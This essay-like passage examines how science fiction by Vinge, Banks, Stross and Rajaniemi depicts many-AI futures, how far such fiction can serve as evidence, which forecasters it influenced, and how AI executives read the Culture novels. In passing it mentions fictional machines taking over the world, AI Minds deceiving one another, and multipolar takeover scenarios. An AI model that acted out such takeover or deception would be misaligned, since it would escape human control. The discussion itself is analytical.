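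In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", a story about amplified intelligence. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human with an amplified mind, but he once tried something similar. The editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, which reprints Vinge's account, gives Yudkowsky's version of the rule, that characters can't be much smarter than their authors. Similarly, anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

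Writers can use shortcuts to portray minds smarter than their own. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, so a fast mind is easier to write than one with better ideas. An author can also declare that a clever-sounding plan works. In *Excession*, the *Sleeper Service* builds eighty thousand warships in secret, and it looks brilliant partly because Banks decided that nobody would notice.

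Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's view silly, since he had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. But a writer can describe a rocket from the outside without knowing how to build one, whereas a character's reasoning has to appear on the page. Superhuman minds may still be partly predictable from the outside. Finney (1998) pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, and so avoid some human collectors, without understanding people. He suggested that we might use Hanson's arguments from natural selection to learn something equally simple about posthumans. Stross mostly describes the Vile Offspring from the outside, by how much of the solar system they have consumed.

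Vinge concluded that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or senile.

### How each author keeps people in the story

Vinge liked stories about interstellar empires but came to think such empires would probably belong to a posthuman age, and neither he nor his readers were posthuman. In a 2003 interview with Strange Horizons, he called his zones of the galaxy a "gimmick" that let him adjust how far progress could go. He added that in hard science fiction, which tries to get the science right, readers can often see where the author has added something to hold superhuman minds back.

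| Author | What keeps people in the story | How it biases the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Physics confines superhuman minds to the outer part of the galaxy | Weaker civilisations survive without having to defend themselves |
| Banks | The Minds are fond of people, and many of the plots take place at the edges of the Culture | Kindness in machines looks normal, and human agents and hostile neighbours look more important than they might be |
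| Stross | The story follows a family of refugees and an AI that looks like a cat | Somebody always escapes, and a superhuman mind has a reason to talk to them |
| Rajaniemi | Every faction has agreed not to build non-human AI | Human minds stay valuable, and no faction can win by building a better kind of mind |

All four devices make human survival look likelier than the author may have thought. Bostrom remarked in 2002 that films hardly ever show humanity dying out suddenly with nothing to replace it. He thought this might be much more probable than a human victory over robot warriors, but that it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Even Stross, who considers humanity extinct by the end of *Accelerando*, filled the last chapter with simulated people.

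The devices also favour a world with many powers, because a ruler who can't lose leaves an author with little to write about. D. F. Jones ended his first novel about Colossus with the computer in charge of the world, and in the sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), he had to bring in Martians to help people overthrow it. A plot needs at least two sides with a chance of winning, which rules out a secure singleton, but it doesn't need a large number of minds. The *Terminator* films have only one machine and some humans who might beat it.

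A multipolar novel is therefore weak evidence even of what its author expects. Suppose that 90 per cent of writers who expect a multipolar future would put one in a novel, and that 80 per cent of writers who expect a singleton would do the same for the sake of the plot. A reader who starts out thinking that either kind of writer is equally likely, and then reads one multipolar novel, should put the chance that its author expects such a future at only

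0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent.

John Cramer, a physicist and science fiction writer, described another distortion in a 1990 passage quoted by Overcoming Bias. A novelist has to concentrate on a few people, but most real revolutions have thousands of important participants. *Accelerando* puts one family at the centre of events, which gives the flattering but probably wrong impression that a few talented people could have a large effect on a takeoff.

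### Vivid details and the conjunction fallacy

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, argued that trying to correct for these distortions isn't enough, because stories don't contain probabilities. He illustrated this with an unreadable scene in which a hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent, and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. An author has to choose one outcome, even when the characters don't know what will happen.

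People treat a story's outcome as if it had really happened. Yudkowsky once caught himself doing this. Someone had suggested that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer links to make people much more intelligent, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries.

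He also thought that stories start the discussion in the wrong place. Journalists would ask him whether the future would be like the film *2001* or the film *A.I.*, as though those were the only possibilities. Choosing between the Culture, *Accelerando* and the Sobornost has the same fault. We would first need a reason to consider these three rather than any of the futures nobody has written a novel about.

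Details make the problem worse because of the *conjunction fallacy*, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though relations end in every future where both events happen. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

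Suppose someone thinks that each of these claims has a 70 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are:

1. AIs will come to own property.
2. They will grow far richer than people.
3. No single AI will take control.
4. The AIs will dismantle the inner planets.
5. Some people will escape.

If five independent claims each have a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. In Stross's novel, many of those who escape live under continent-sized balloons in Saturn's atmosphere. Even if we give that detail a generous 5 per cent chance, the chance of the whole story falls below 1 per cent, although the balloons make it much easier to picture.

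The arithmetic also shows why some criticism of the novel is unfair. Even if nobody ever lives on Saturn, the first three claims still have a 34 per cent chance of all being true. Those claims matter most to a forecaster, who can debate them without considering the balloons on Saturn.

### What an author has to work out

Novels do have one advantage over most forecasts. A novelist has to decide what a particular person does in a machine economy, while a forecaster can just write that people will "adapt". In the eighth chapter of *Accelerando*, reprinted in part in *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, new arrivals on Saturn get a list of frequently asked questions. They learn from it that food, housing and monster trucks are free, that they probably have no skills anyone will pay for, and that some things are legal but stupid, such as signing a financial contract with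 anything that runs Economics 2.0.

That warning contains a serious argument that freedom of contract protects people only if they can judge what they are signing, which they couldn't do if a far cleverer mind had written the contract. The novel provides no evidence that this will happen, but the argument doesn't depend on the novel. Stross may have reached it sooner because he had to write the list. Yudkowsky worries that readers will borrow such ideas instead of having their own.

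Another reason the LessWrong post gives for trusting the novel is that Stross, unlike some people who publish AI scenarios, wasn't trying to bring about a political result. But he did want to tell a good story that humans could understand, and the post acknowledges that this introduced its own bias. His opinions also show in the novel, which makes fun of tax collectors, patent law and dot-com boom enthusiasts.

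### Good physics and "laughable" economics

In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson complained that writers and fans of hard science fiction often combine reasonable physics with "laughable economic assumptions". They work out the engineering of starships and virtual reality carefully, but few of them know much social science. He also criticized economists, who understand social science but, when they look more than a few years ahead, ignore particular technologies and assume that the economy will carry on much as it does now.

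Stross's *Neptune's Brood* fits the complaint fairly well, since its starships are believable but its lenders accept almost no interest. Still, Stross and Banks thought about economics, which many writers of space adventures don't.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky describes a study he commissioned from the research firm Arb to measure how well Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein predicted the future. They were the three most famous science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Karnofsky chose them because people remember them for entertaining stories, so he couldn't be accused of picking forecasters who were famous for having been right.

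Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions. Scorers marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. They also recorded whether it was about technology alone or about its effects on the economy or culture. The figures below cover predictions made at least thirty years ahead and leave out those marked ambiguous. The last column is the total minus the technology predictions.

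| Writer | All predictions correct | Technology alone | Effects on economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did worse on the economy and culture than on technology. Together they got 51 per cent of the technology predictions right and 35 per cent of the others. Hanson would expect this, although Asimov and Heinlein made few of the predictions and the two kinds may not have been equally difficult. The result is discouraging for novels about machine societies, which are mostly about technology's effects on the economy and culture.

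In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two off the ground. Heinlein predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that people would still be looking for a cure. He got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right.

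Whether 45 per cent is a good score depends on how surprising the predictions were, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Karnofsky thought the overall record was fine. In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) found the three writers neither great nor terrible. Arb never scored their fiction, so these results show how well they predicted without a plot to worry about, and their novels would probably do worse.

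The programmer Dan Luu was much less impressed by futurists. He rated the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions 3 per cent accurate and Ray Kurzweil's 7 per cent. Kurzweil's admirers had claimed 86 per cent, and Luu checked the same list they cited, so the score depends heavily on who grades it. In Luu's view, the worst forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything, while the better ones knew their subject in depth and learned from their mistakes. *Accelerando* also relies heavily on exponential growth, though Stross has it stall for a while.

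### Stross on the AI bubble

By early October 2025, Stross had made a forecast about AI that we can now check. In his comments on the LessWrong post, he called the AI boom a "hype bubble" and said he was "pretty certain it's going to burst in the next few months". The post's author agreed that there was a bubble, but replied that the internet came to dominate the market after the dot-com crash.

The next few months passed without a crash. By February 2026, the four big platform companies had announced $650 billion of AI investment and investors were worrying that it wouldn't pay off, according to the technology analyst Evans (2026). CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* reported that by September some Wall Street analysts thought the boom in AI shares was ending. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Stock Market Bloodbath Spikes Fears of AI Bubble Bursting*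 that major AI shares were falling heavily by 30 October. On 23 November, the economist Baker (2026) wrote in *The AI Bubble* that many of the major AI companies were "hugely down for the year", especially Nvidia, though he thought they might partly recover.

On 4 December Nvidia fell another 7.6 per cent, while most American shares outside technology rose, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). Investors doubted that AI would earn enough to justify the money spent on chips and data centres. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) also blamed much of the day's fall on a report that Nvidia was delaying its quarterly accounts.

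Stross was therefore about a year early. His forecast specified "the next few months", so it was wrong, though a generous scorer might call it a near miss, as Kurzweil's admirers did when he was out by a year or two. Stross had also said that the AI of 2025 was "definitely not actual intelligence-in-a-box", and share prices can't show whether he was right about that. British railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s because investors had paid too much for them, but the railways kept running. AI models kept improving throughout the year in which Stross expected the crash.

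## Did the novels shape how forecasters think?

Stross could have changed how better forecasters think even if he is a poor forecaster himself. Much of what forecasters write about a world of many AIs resembles his fiction or Rajaniemi's, with companies that run themselves, workers who copy themselves, and people who live on old savings.

One explanation is that the novels taught forecasters to imagine many AIs. Popular films showed a single machine becoming self-aware, and few economists were trying to describe what life among many AIs would be like, so novelists did it. Another is that novelists and forecasters drew on the same people and ideas, since in the 1990s many of them read the same books and argued on the same mailing list. It is also possible that the novels only illustrate what we could have learned from economics anyway. An economist who puts copyable workers into an ordinary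 model gets a multipolar future without drawing on fiction. Hanson's grant proposal to Open Philanthropy described economics as a discipline that "focuses mainly on positive analysis of multi-polar social scenarios", where "positive" means asking what would happen rather than what should.

Resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence. A good case needs an acknowledgement, a particular borrowed mechanism or term, dates in the right order, and no likelier source. Stross's theory about transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology, shows how a case can fail. He argues that the movement descends from Russian Cosmism, the philosophy of Fyodorov that Rajaniemi gave to the Sobornost. The two are similar, and Fyodorov came first. But Gwern objects that hardly any of Fyodorov's work was available in the West at the time, and that Stross offers no evidence that anyone there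 knew or cared about it.

### Uploads before *Accelerando*

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec described uploading in enough detail for other people to reason about it. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a patient's brain, writes a program that imitates it, and compares the two. It then removes the layer and repeats the process until the skull is empty and the patient is running on a computer. Moravec pointed out that such a program could be copied.

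Stross borrowed openly from Moravec. Manfred uses Moravec's name for the method that uploaded the lobsters. In the online conversation *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), Stross recommended *Mind Children* to a sceptic who couldn't see how a singularity would happen. But The Space Review reports his view that Moravec and Kurzweil "contaminated" Vinge's original idea with dubious assumptions.

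Someone else in the 2012 conversation suggested that the idea of the singularity began with "Souls in Silicon", which Moravec wrote with the novelist Frederik Pohl for the magazine *Omni* in November 1993. Stross replied that Vinge's essay had come out in March of that year, and that Vinge had already described the idea informally in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). He traced its roots further back to Olaf Stapledon, a British philosopher who wrote novels in the 1930s. In Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), people grow enormous artificial brains, which then take over. So novelists and forecasters had been in contact for some time, and a few people wrote both fiction and forecasts.

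Hanson's "If Uploads Come First" appeared in 1994 in *Extropy*, a small transhumanist magazine. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* lists several other pieces he wrote for it. In "Lilliputian Uploads" (1995), minds a few hundred times faster than ours live in bodies a few millimetres high. In a 1994 exchange on "nanarchy", or automated police and defence, he argued with Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. Drexler feared a sudden transition to a world with nanotechnology. Hanson doubted it would be so sudden, and was more afraid of people trying to solve politics by building tiny robots "to rule us all". He took the same side against Yudkowsky fourteen years later.

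Stross says he wrote "Lobsters", the first *Accelerando* story, in 1998 or early 1999. That is probably right, since the blogger lethargic_man remembers reading it in 1999, two years before *Asimov's* printed it. Hanson's essay is therefore about four years older than "Lobsters" and sixteen years older than *The Quantum Thief*, so neither could have given him the idea.

Other science fiction may have helped shape Hanson's thinking. On his page "The Economics of Science Fiction", he lists the 1994 essay among papers that apply economics to the kinds of assumptions science fiction starts from. He calls such work an "unfilled niche" and recommends a book about technologies with very wide uses, such as steam engines and electricity, but names no novels. If we take his description literally, he took the essay's question from science fiction and used economics to answer it.

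### The Extropians list

Readers of *Extropy* also had an email list, which began in 1991. Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Finney all wrote to it when few people outside such circles took their subjects seriously. In 2025 Stross told AFP that the list was one of his inspirations for *Accelerando*. He remembered "some interesting and very odd people", strongly libertarian, who discussed self-improving AI, the singularity, cryonics and space colonies.

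He probably found the Matrioshka brain there. Robert Bradbury, a regular on the list, coined the name in the late 1990s, and Manfred already uses it in "Lobsters".

According to AFP, Stross also believes that Kurzweil "strip-mined" the list for his books. The list can't have been a source for all of them, because Kurzweil published *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in 1990, before the list existed. But it might explain why the Fourmilab reviewer found *Accelerando* so close to Kurzweil's later book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Two writers who followed the same conversations could easily imagine similar futures without either copying the other.

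#### Hanson invites 34 people

Hanson organised a debate about Vinge's singularity because he thought people who discussed it never stuck to one topic long enough to examine it properly. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) records the debate and names all 34 people he invited to comment. They included the novelists Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, but not Stross, Banks or Rajaniemi. Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, Moravec and Drexler were also invited, as were the economists Brad DeLong and Hal Varian, and Cosma Shalizi, who later worked out how long it would take to compute a planned economy.

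Thirteen people commented, and Vinge replied to them. Anybody could then join the discussion on the Extropians list for two weeks that September. Hanson later posted a selection of fifteen messages, including Finney's comparison of people with butterflies.

Hanson argued from the history of economic growth, which had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while the only processor, the human brain, got no faster. Computers had since become much faster without speeding up growth very much. Even if growth came to depend on total computing power, he expected the economy to double about every two years, which might still be slower than Vinge had in mind.

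Vinge answered that he was making a much simpler claim, that superhuman intelligence looked possible within some years and that progress after that would be harder to understand. He ranked some scenarios but called it foolish to bet on them. He considered a very hard takeoff, spread across huge numbers of small connected devices, the most likely. The second most likely was that there would be no singularity, because software would become too complicated to manage. "Metaman", a gentle takeoff in which people and machines together form a kind of global organism, tied for third place with the amplification of human intelligence.

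Hanson gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge wouldn't defend his opinions about how soon or how fast those changes would happen. Vinge gave forecasters a subject, but they mostly made their own arguments about it, and his novels don't seem to have taught them how a machine society would work.

One participant, Damien Sullivan, did reason from fiction, though he used it for comparison and took his evidence from economic history. He compared world trade with the galaxy in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where civilisations high in the Beyond trade goods that nobody lower down can make for raw materials and art. He thought rich countries do something similar. In the novel, physics prevents poorer regions from catching up, whereas poorer regions on Earth lack mass literacy, reliable contracts and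 general trust. Sullivan also compared markets with the Great Link in *Star Trek*, an ocean of shape-shifting beings who share their thoughts. He concluded that companies were already a kind of superintelligence, since no one person fully understands a Boeing 747.

Sullivan's message also shows how hard it is to trace where an image came from. He was responding to remarks by Vinge about corporations and about bacterial conjugation, in which one bacterium passes genes to another. In "Lobsters", which Stross wrote at about the same time, companies trade ownership of their subsidiaries the way bacteria trade genes. Stross may have got the comparison from the list, but he had trained as a pharmacist and probably already knew that bacteria exchange genes.

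### Did Rajaniemi read Hanson?

In the acknowledgements to *Accelerando*, Stross thanks the people who read his early drafts, including Rajaniemi, Ken MacLeod and Broderick. Broderick had been on Hanson's list of invitees and had published *The Spike*, a nonfiction book about the singularity, in 1997. Stross doesn't list Hanson among the readers, although he asks anyone he has left out to blame his memory.

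As a graduate student, Rajaniemi met Stross through Writers' Bloc, a group in Edinburgh. He told Gwern that he remembered talking to Stross about Cosmism and *The Quantum Thief*. Rajaniemi had read a Stross novel full of uploaded minds well before he published his own.

The link with Hanson is much weaker. Hockings compares Rajaniemi's gogols to Hanson's ems, and the dates would allow a connection, but this is a reader's comparison. Gwern traces many of the trilogy's sources, partly with Rajaniemi's help, and says its ideal reader would know Yudkowsky's early writing, but he doesn't mention Hanson. In 2016, Hanson listed Rajaniemi among the people who had endorsed *The Age of Em*, along with Vinge, Brin and Benford. By then the trilogy had been complete for two years, so the endorsement doesn't show what Rajaniemi had read before he wrote it.

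Fiction might also have influenced a forecaster. Hanson's *The Age of Em* predicts that copies of one person will form "copy clans", which Slate Star Codex quotes him as calling a natural unit for finance, law and politics. Rajaniemi had published a novel about such clans six years earlier. Still, Hanson had been writing about copied workers since 1994 and had discussed Shulman's superorganisms on his blog, so he could have thought of clans without help from a novelist.

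### Orion's Arm

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, helped invent a fictional society of many AIs before he became well known as a forecaster. It belongs to Orion's Arm, a universe that volunteers write together online. Orion's Arm's *The Early Years* says that M. Alan Kazlev and Donna Malcolm Hirsekorn started the project on 6 June 2000, and that Sandberg, who is sometimes credited as a co-founder, joined later that month. He wrote so much over the next eighteen months that members call this period the "Sandbergian Era". Kazlev had modelled the early part of the timeline partly on *Big Ideas, Grand Vision*, a setting of Sandberg's in which each human colony among the stars develops in its own way.

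In Orion's Arm, godlike AIs rule separate empires thousands of years from now. Some people find these empires comforting, others stifling, and the adventurous live outside them. Kazlev wanted to avoid both the murderous machines of *Terminator* and the belief that everybody would ascend together. He argued that microbes gained new places to live when complex animals appeared in the Cambrian period, rather than becoming obsolete, and that ordinary people might do the same in a world of superhuman minds. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the AI gods could withdraw their support, while animals can't choose to stop feeding the microbes in their bodies.

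A novel did influence the people who imagined the many AIs of Orion's Arm. Kazlev had read *Hyperion* and liked its AI-ruled civilisation linked by wormholes, and the project soon adopted its own wormhole network. But Kazlev and his friends were building a fictional world rather than making forecasts. Orion's Arm didn't introduce Sandberg to the singularity, since he was already interested enough in it for Hanson to invite him to the 1998 debate. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical study of how to emulate a brain, which mostly covers scanning and computing requirements and owes little to fiction about galactic empires.

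Orion's Arm also made Anders Sandberg a character. In *Sandberg, Anders*, a group of transhumanists in orbit elects a copy of a simulated Sandberg as its chief, possibly as a joke.

### What later forecasters cite

Bostrom's paper "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) warns that competition could favour minds that do nothing but work, until art, play and perhaps consciousness had disappeared. Hanson is a likelier source for this than the *Accelerando* stories, though Bostrom might have read those, since *Asimov's* had printed most of them by then. Bostrom had already analysed uploads in the 1998 debate, and that November he used Hanson's scenario of a race to colonise space as his example of a world without a singleton. The chapter on multipolar futures in *Superintelligence* (2014) also relies on Hanson's work on uploads and Shulman's on superorganisms.

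When Hanson introduces emulations in *The Age of Em*, he lists fiction by Arthur C. Clarke, Greg Egan, Brin, Vinge and Stross alongside earlier nonfiction. He credits novelists with the idea of uploads, but his argument about wages doesn't depend on their work. He wanted the book to sound more like a history text or a business casebook than like science fiction. He also dismissed the fast takeoff of a single AI as resembling "a super-villain comic book plot". Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, thought this unfair because Hanson had just described the sex lives of uploaded minds in tiny robot bodies.

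Science fiction readers recognised Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* as science fiction. Lee (2017), in the *Book Reviews* column of the British science fiction magazine *Interzone*, says that the book struggles to deny its "obviously science fictional content". Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, compares it to a first novel, such as *The Quantum Thief*, in which an author releases years of ideas at once. He expected future writers of fiction about uploads to define their work partly by its relation to Hanson's scenario. Brin and Vinge also wrote essays about the book for the magazine *Cryonics*, according to *Media about The Age of Em*.

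Of the forecasters, Alexander seems the most likely to have learned from *Accelerando*. In his 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, he said that the Vile Offspring and their economy had stayed with him longer than most of the novel. He called that economy "mostly a black box", which Hanson's book had opened. The review also introduced an "ascended economy", in which companies replace their workers, managers and finally owners with machines until nobody in the economy is human.

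That is close to what happens in *Accelerando*, but when Alexander developed the idea in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, he didn't mention Stross. He said the British philosopher Nick Land had inspired him, and he took several assumptions from Hanson. In his own example, one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to dig up steel, and the two trade with each other until they have covered the universe. Alexander then doubted this scenario. The first companies must sell to humans, and later ones sell to those companies, so the chain should lead back to somebody's wishes unless a closed loop forms by accident. He thought it more likely that a superintelligence "will explode while still in the lab".

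Stross may have prepared Alexander to find Land's idea plausible. Even if he didn't, some fiction reached Alexander through Land, who quoted *Neuromancer* and *Blade Runner* in his essays of the 1990s. But the idea of factories that keep running without people is older than any of these works. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), survivors of a war try to stop automatic factories from using up everything left on Earth, and eventually trick them into fighting each other over tungsten.

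Andrew Critch's 2021 essay on multipolar failure has a similar plot. Companies automate their management, trade more and more with other automated companies, and gradually use up things people need to stay alive. Its title echoes Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019), so Critch had at least that forecast in mind.

Among forecasters, Yudkowsky most clearly acknowledges a novelist's influence. He has written that he decided what to do with his life as a teenager, when he read Vinge's note about why he couldn't write a sequel to "Bookworm, Run!". But he went on to become the best-known advocate of the view that one AI could take over, so the lesson he drew wasn't about many competing AIs. He also discussed Banks's Culture in a 2008 essay, mainly to complain that its Minds leave people without an important part to play. Banks seems to have affected Yudkowsky's hopes for the future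 more than his expectations.

The 2025 post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* uses a novel more directly than any of these works. Its author recommends *Accelerando* for "getting some intuitions" about a world in which many powers stay in balance. The novel made other people's expectations easier to examine, but after compiling the excerpts, the author still thought such a world unlikely.

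### Weighing the three explanations

The dates fit in all six of these cases, so the other conditions have to separate them.

| Possible influence | Acknowledged? | What they share | Likelier source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec on Stross | Yes | How to upload a brain | None obvious |
| Extropians list on Stross | Yes | The Matrioshka brain | None obvious |
| Simmons on Orion's Arm | Yes | AI rule and wormholes | None obvious |
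| Hanson on Rajaniemi | Only later praise | Copied workers | Stross or Moravec |
| Stross on "Ascended Economy?" | Only in the earlier review | Companies without people | Land and Hanson |
| Stross on the 2025 LessWrong post | Yes | A whole scenario | None obvious |

The best-supported explanation is that the novelists and forecasters drew on the same people and ideas. Stross names these sources himself, and Broderick and Sandberg moved between fiction and forecasting. Shared sources don't explain everything, because people on the same mailing list still disagreed about whether to expect many minds or one. Economics explains part of that disagreement. Hanson used it to argue that there would be many competing minds, and he published his argument before Stross or Rajaniemi began writing these books.

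There is less evidence that the novels shaped forecasters' conclusions. Peter McCluskey, another of Hanson's invitees, reviewed Stross's novel in December 2005 and called it "an entertaining collection of loosely related anecdotes". Stross himself said in 2023, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reprinted on his blog, that science fiction writers are entertainers and not futurists. But novels could still have influenced forecasters in ways that citations don't show. Someone who read Vinge at fourteen and economics at twenty-five would probably cite only the economics, and might not remember which first made a world of many machine minds seem possible.

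Researchers could test some of this in the archives of the Extropians list. If members were already discussing companies that run without people before June 2001, when *Asimov's* printed "Lobsters", then they didn't get the idea from the published story. If such discussions began only afterwards, and people mentioned the story, Stross would have a much better claim to have influenced them. Stross's letters to Broderick and Rajaniemi, and their comments on his drafts, might show which ideas the writers exchanged in Edinburgh and which came from the list.

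For Rajaniemi, a simple start would be to listen to the recording behind Danaylov (2014), *Sci-Fi Author Hannu Rajaniemi on his Quantum Thief Trilogy*. The interview runs more than ninety minutes and took place two years before Rajaniemi endorsed Hanson's book. An early outline of the trilogy with a note about Hanson would be better evidence, since people tend to misremember where they got their ideas.

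Hanson, Bostrom, Alexander and Critch could say what fiction they had read and when, but that would show only that they had the chance to learn from it. A dated letter in which one of them changed a forecast because of a novel would be much stronger evidence that they did. Early notes in which Hanson worked out falling wages from the cost of copying, without mentioning fiction, would support the economic explanation. So would economists who reached the same result independently, with no connection to the list or to science fiction.

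## What AI company leaders took from the Culture novels

Forecasters seldom mention Banks, but the people who run AI companies often praise him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have recommended or discussed the Culture novels in public. A reader who likes the novels might want only the Culture's long life, freedom from work and machines that are fond of people, without wanting a society in which many Minds keep watch on each other.

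### Hassabis wants one laboratory

Hassabis seems to have known the novels longest. In a 2023 *New York Times* interview, he recommended *Consider Phlebas* and said he had read it while making the video game *Theme Park* (1994) as a teenager. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, by the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026), collects this and similar remarks. He has called the series "brilliant" and "formative", and "the best picture of a post-AGI future". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. In an earlier interview, which DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) dates to September of that year, he said the novels showed how the universe would look once humanity had built AI and lived alongside it.

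The AI Hassabis says he wants to build doesn't sound much like one of Banks's Minds, which have opinions of their own and vote. In Google DeepMind's 2022 interview *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, he preferred to think of AI as a tool or an oracle, like the world's best encyclopedia, with no opinions or goals of its own about how to use what it knows. He thought conscious systems would probably want to set their own goals, which worried him.

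Hassabis does share Banks's hope of abundance. In 2022 he imagined AI making energy almost free by getting fusion to work or by finding better materials for solar power. In a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), he said that a world without scarcity would need a new kind of economic system, probably not one we have tried. He called on economists to come up with one, but didn't mention the planned economy run by machines that Banks had already proposed.

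At Stanford he also said that, given a magic wand, he would have had a single research centre like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, build AGI, perhaps ten years later than companies will. He regards the present race as a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that takes extra time to make its AI safe falls behind one that doesn't. A single laboratory could still build many Minds, so this isn't quite a preference for one AI. But he sees competition between developers mainly as a danger, and he has adopted Banks's ideas of abundance and coexistence without the rivalry.

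Besides Banks's novels, Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* also influenced Hassabis. According to a sample of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him on the website of the bookseller Ex Libris, Hassabis was about thirty when he discovered the novel's hero, Ender, a gifted, bullied boy who saves humanity, and he identified with him strongly. Hassabis founded DeepMind a few years later.

### Musk borrows a device

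On 17 June 2018 Musk described himself as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". The following year he advised people to read *The Player of Games* and *Surface Detail* before *Excession*. According to Language Log's *The future of AI*, he told the VivaTech conference in 2024 that AI would probably bring Banks's "space socialism". His family office is called Excession. SpaceX lands its rockets on barges named after two Culture ships, *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, according to The Freethinker's *Science fiction and the tech billionaires* (2023). The ships appear in *The Player of Games*, though Boucher and McAvan say the names come from *Excession* and belong to the rockets.

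Musk presumably knows that the Culture has many Minds, since he recommends *Excession*, in which they deceive and fight each other. But his remarks about Banks concern politics and plenty, and his clearest borrowing is the *neural lace*, a mesh that Banks's characters can have in their brains, which links them to machines and can record their minds. In 2016 Musk warned that people living beside a far more intelligent AI would be like house cats, and suggested a neural lace to keep up. The same year, he helped found Neuralink, which makes brain implants. Banks also compared the Culture's people to pets, but he was willing to accept that status for them, and their laces don't change it.

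By April 2025 Musk sounded less hopeful. Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* quotes him as saying that humanity increasingly looked like "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. The Minds in the Culture novels have no practical need for people either, but they keep people around because they like them.

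Zuckerberg has said much less. In 2015 he chose *The Player of Games* for A Year of Books, his online book club, and introduced it as a story about an advanced civilisation with AI and a vibrant culture. The choice shows only that he read the book or meant to. There is even less evidence about Sam Altman of OpenAI. Boucher and McAvan's abstract lists him among people who have declared a preference for Banks, but the article cites only commentators who think OpenAI's plans resemble the Culture.

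### Amodei and the winning strategy

Amodei is the only one of the four to have built an argument on a Culture novel. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on how well things could go with powerful AI, ends by discussing *The Player of Games*. The novel's hero travels from the Culture to a cruel empire that chooses its leaders through a game so complex that people's play reflects their politics. He beats the emperor by playing as a citizen of the Culture would. Amodei concludes that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy", even in a game designed by a society that believes in ruthless competition.

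Amodei's other reason, which doesn't depend on the novel, is that most people find fairness, cooperation and autonomy hard to argue against, and small decisions based on them add up, whereas destructive impulses tend not to. For example, someone who agrees that children shouldn't die of disease will soon agree that this applies to everyone's children. He thinks such steps lead towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could get us there sooner.

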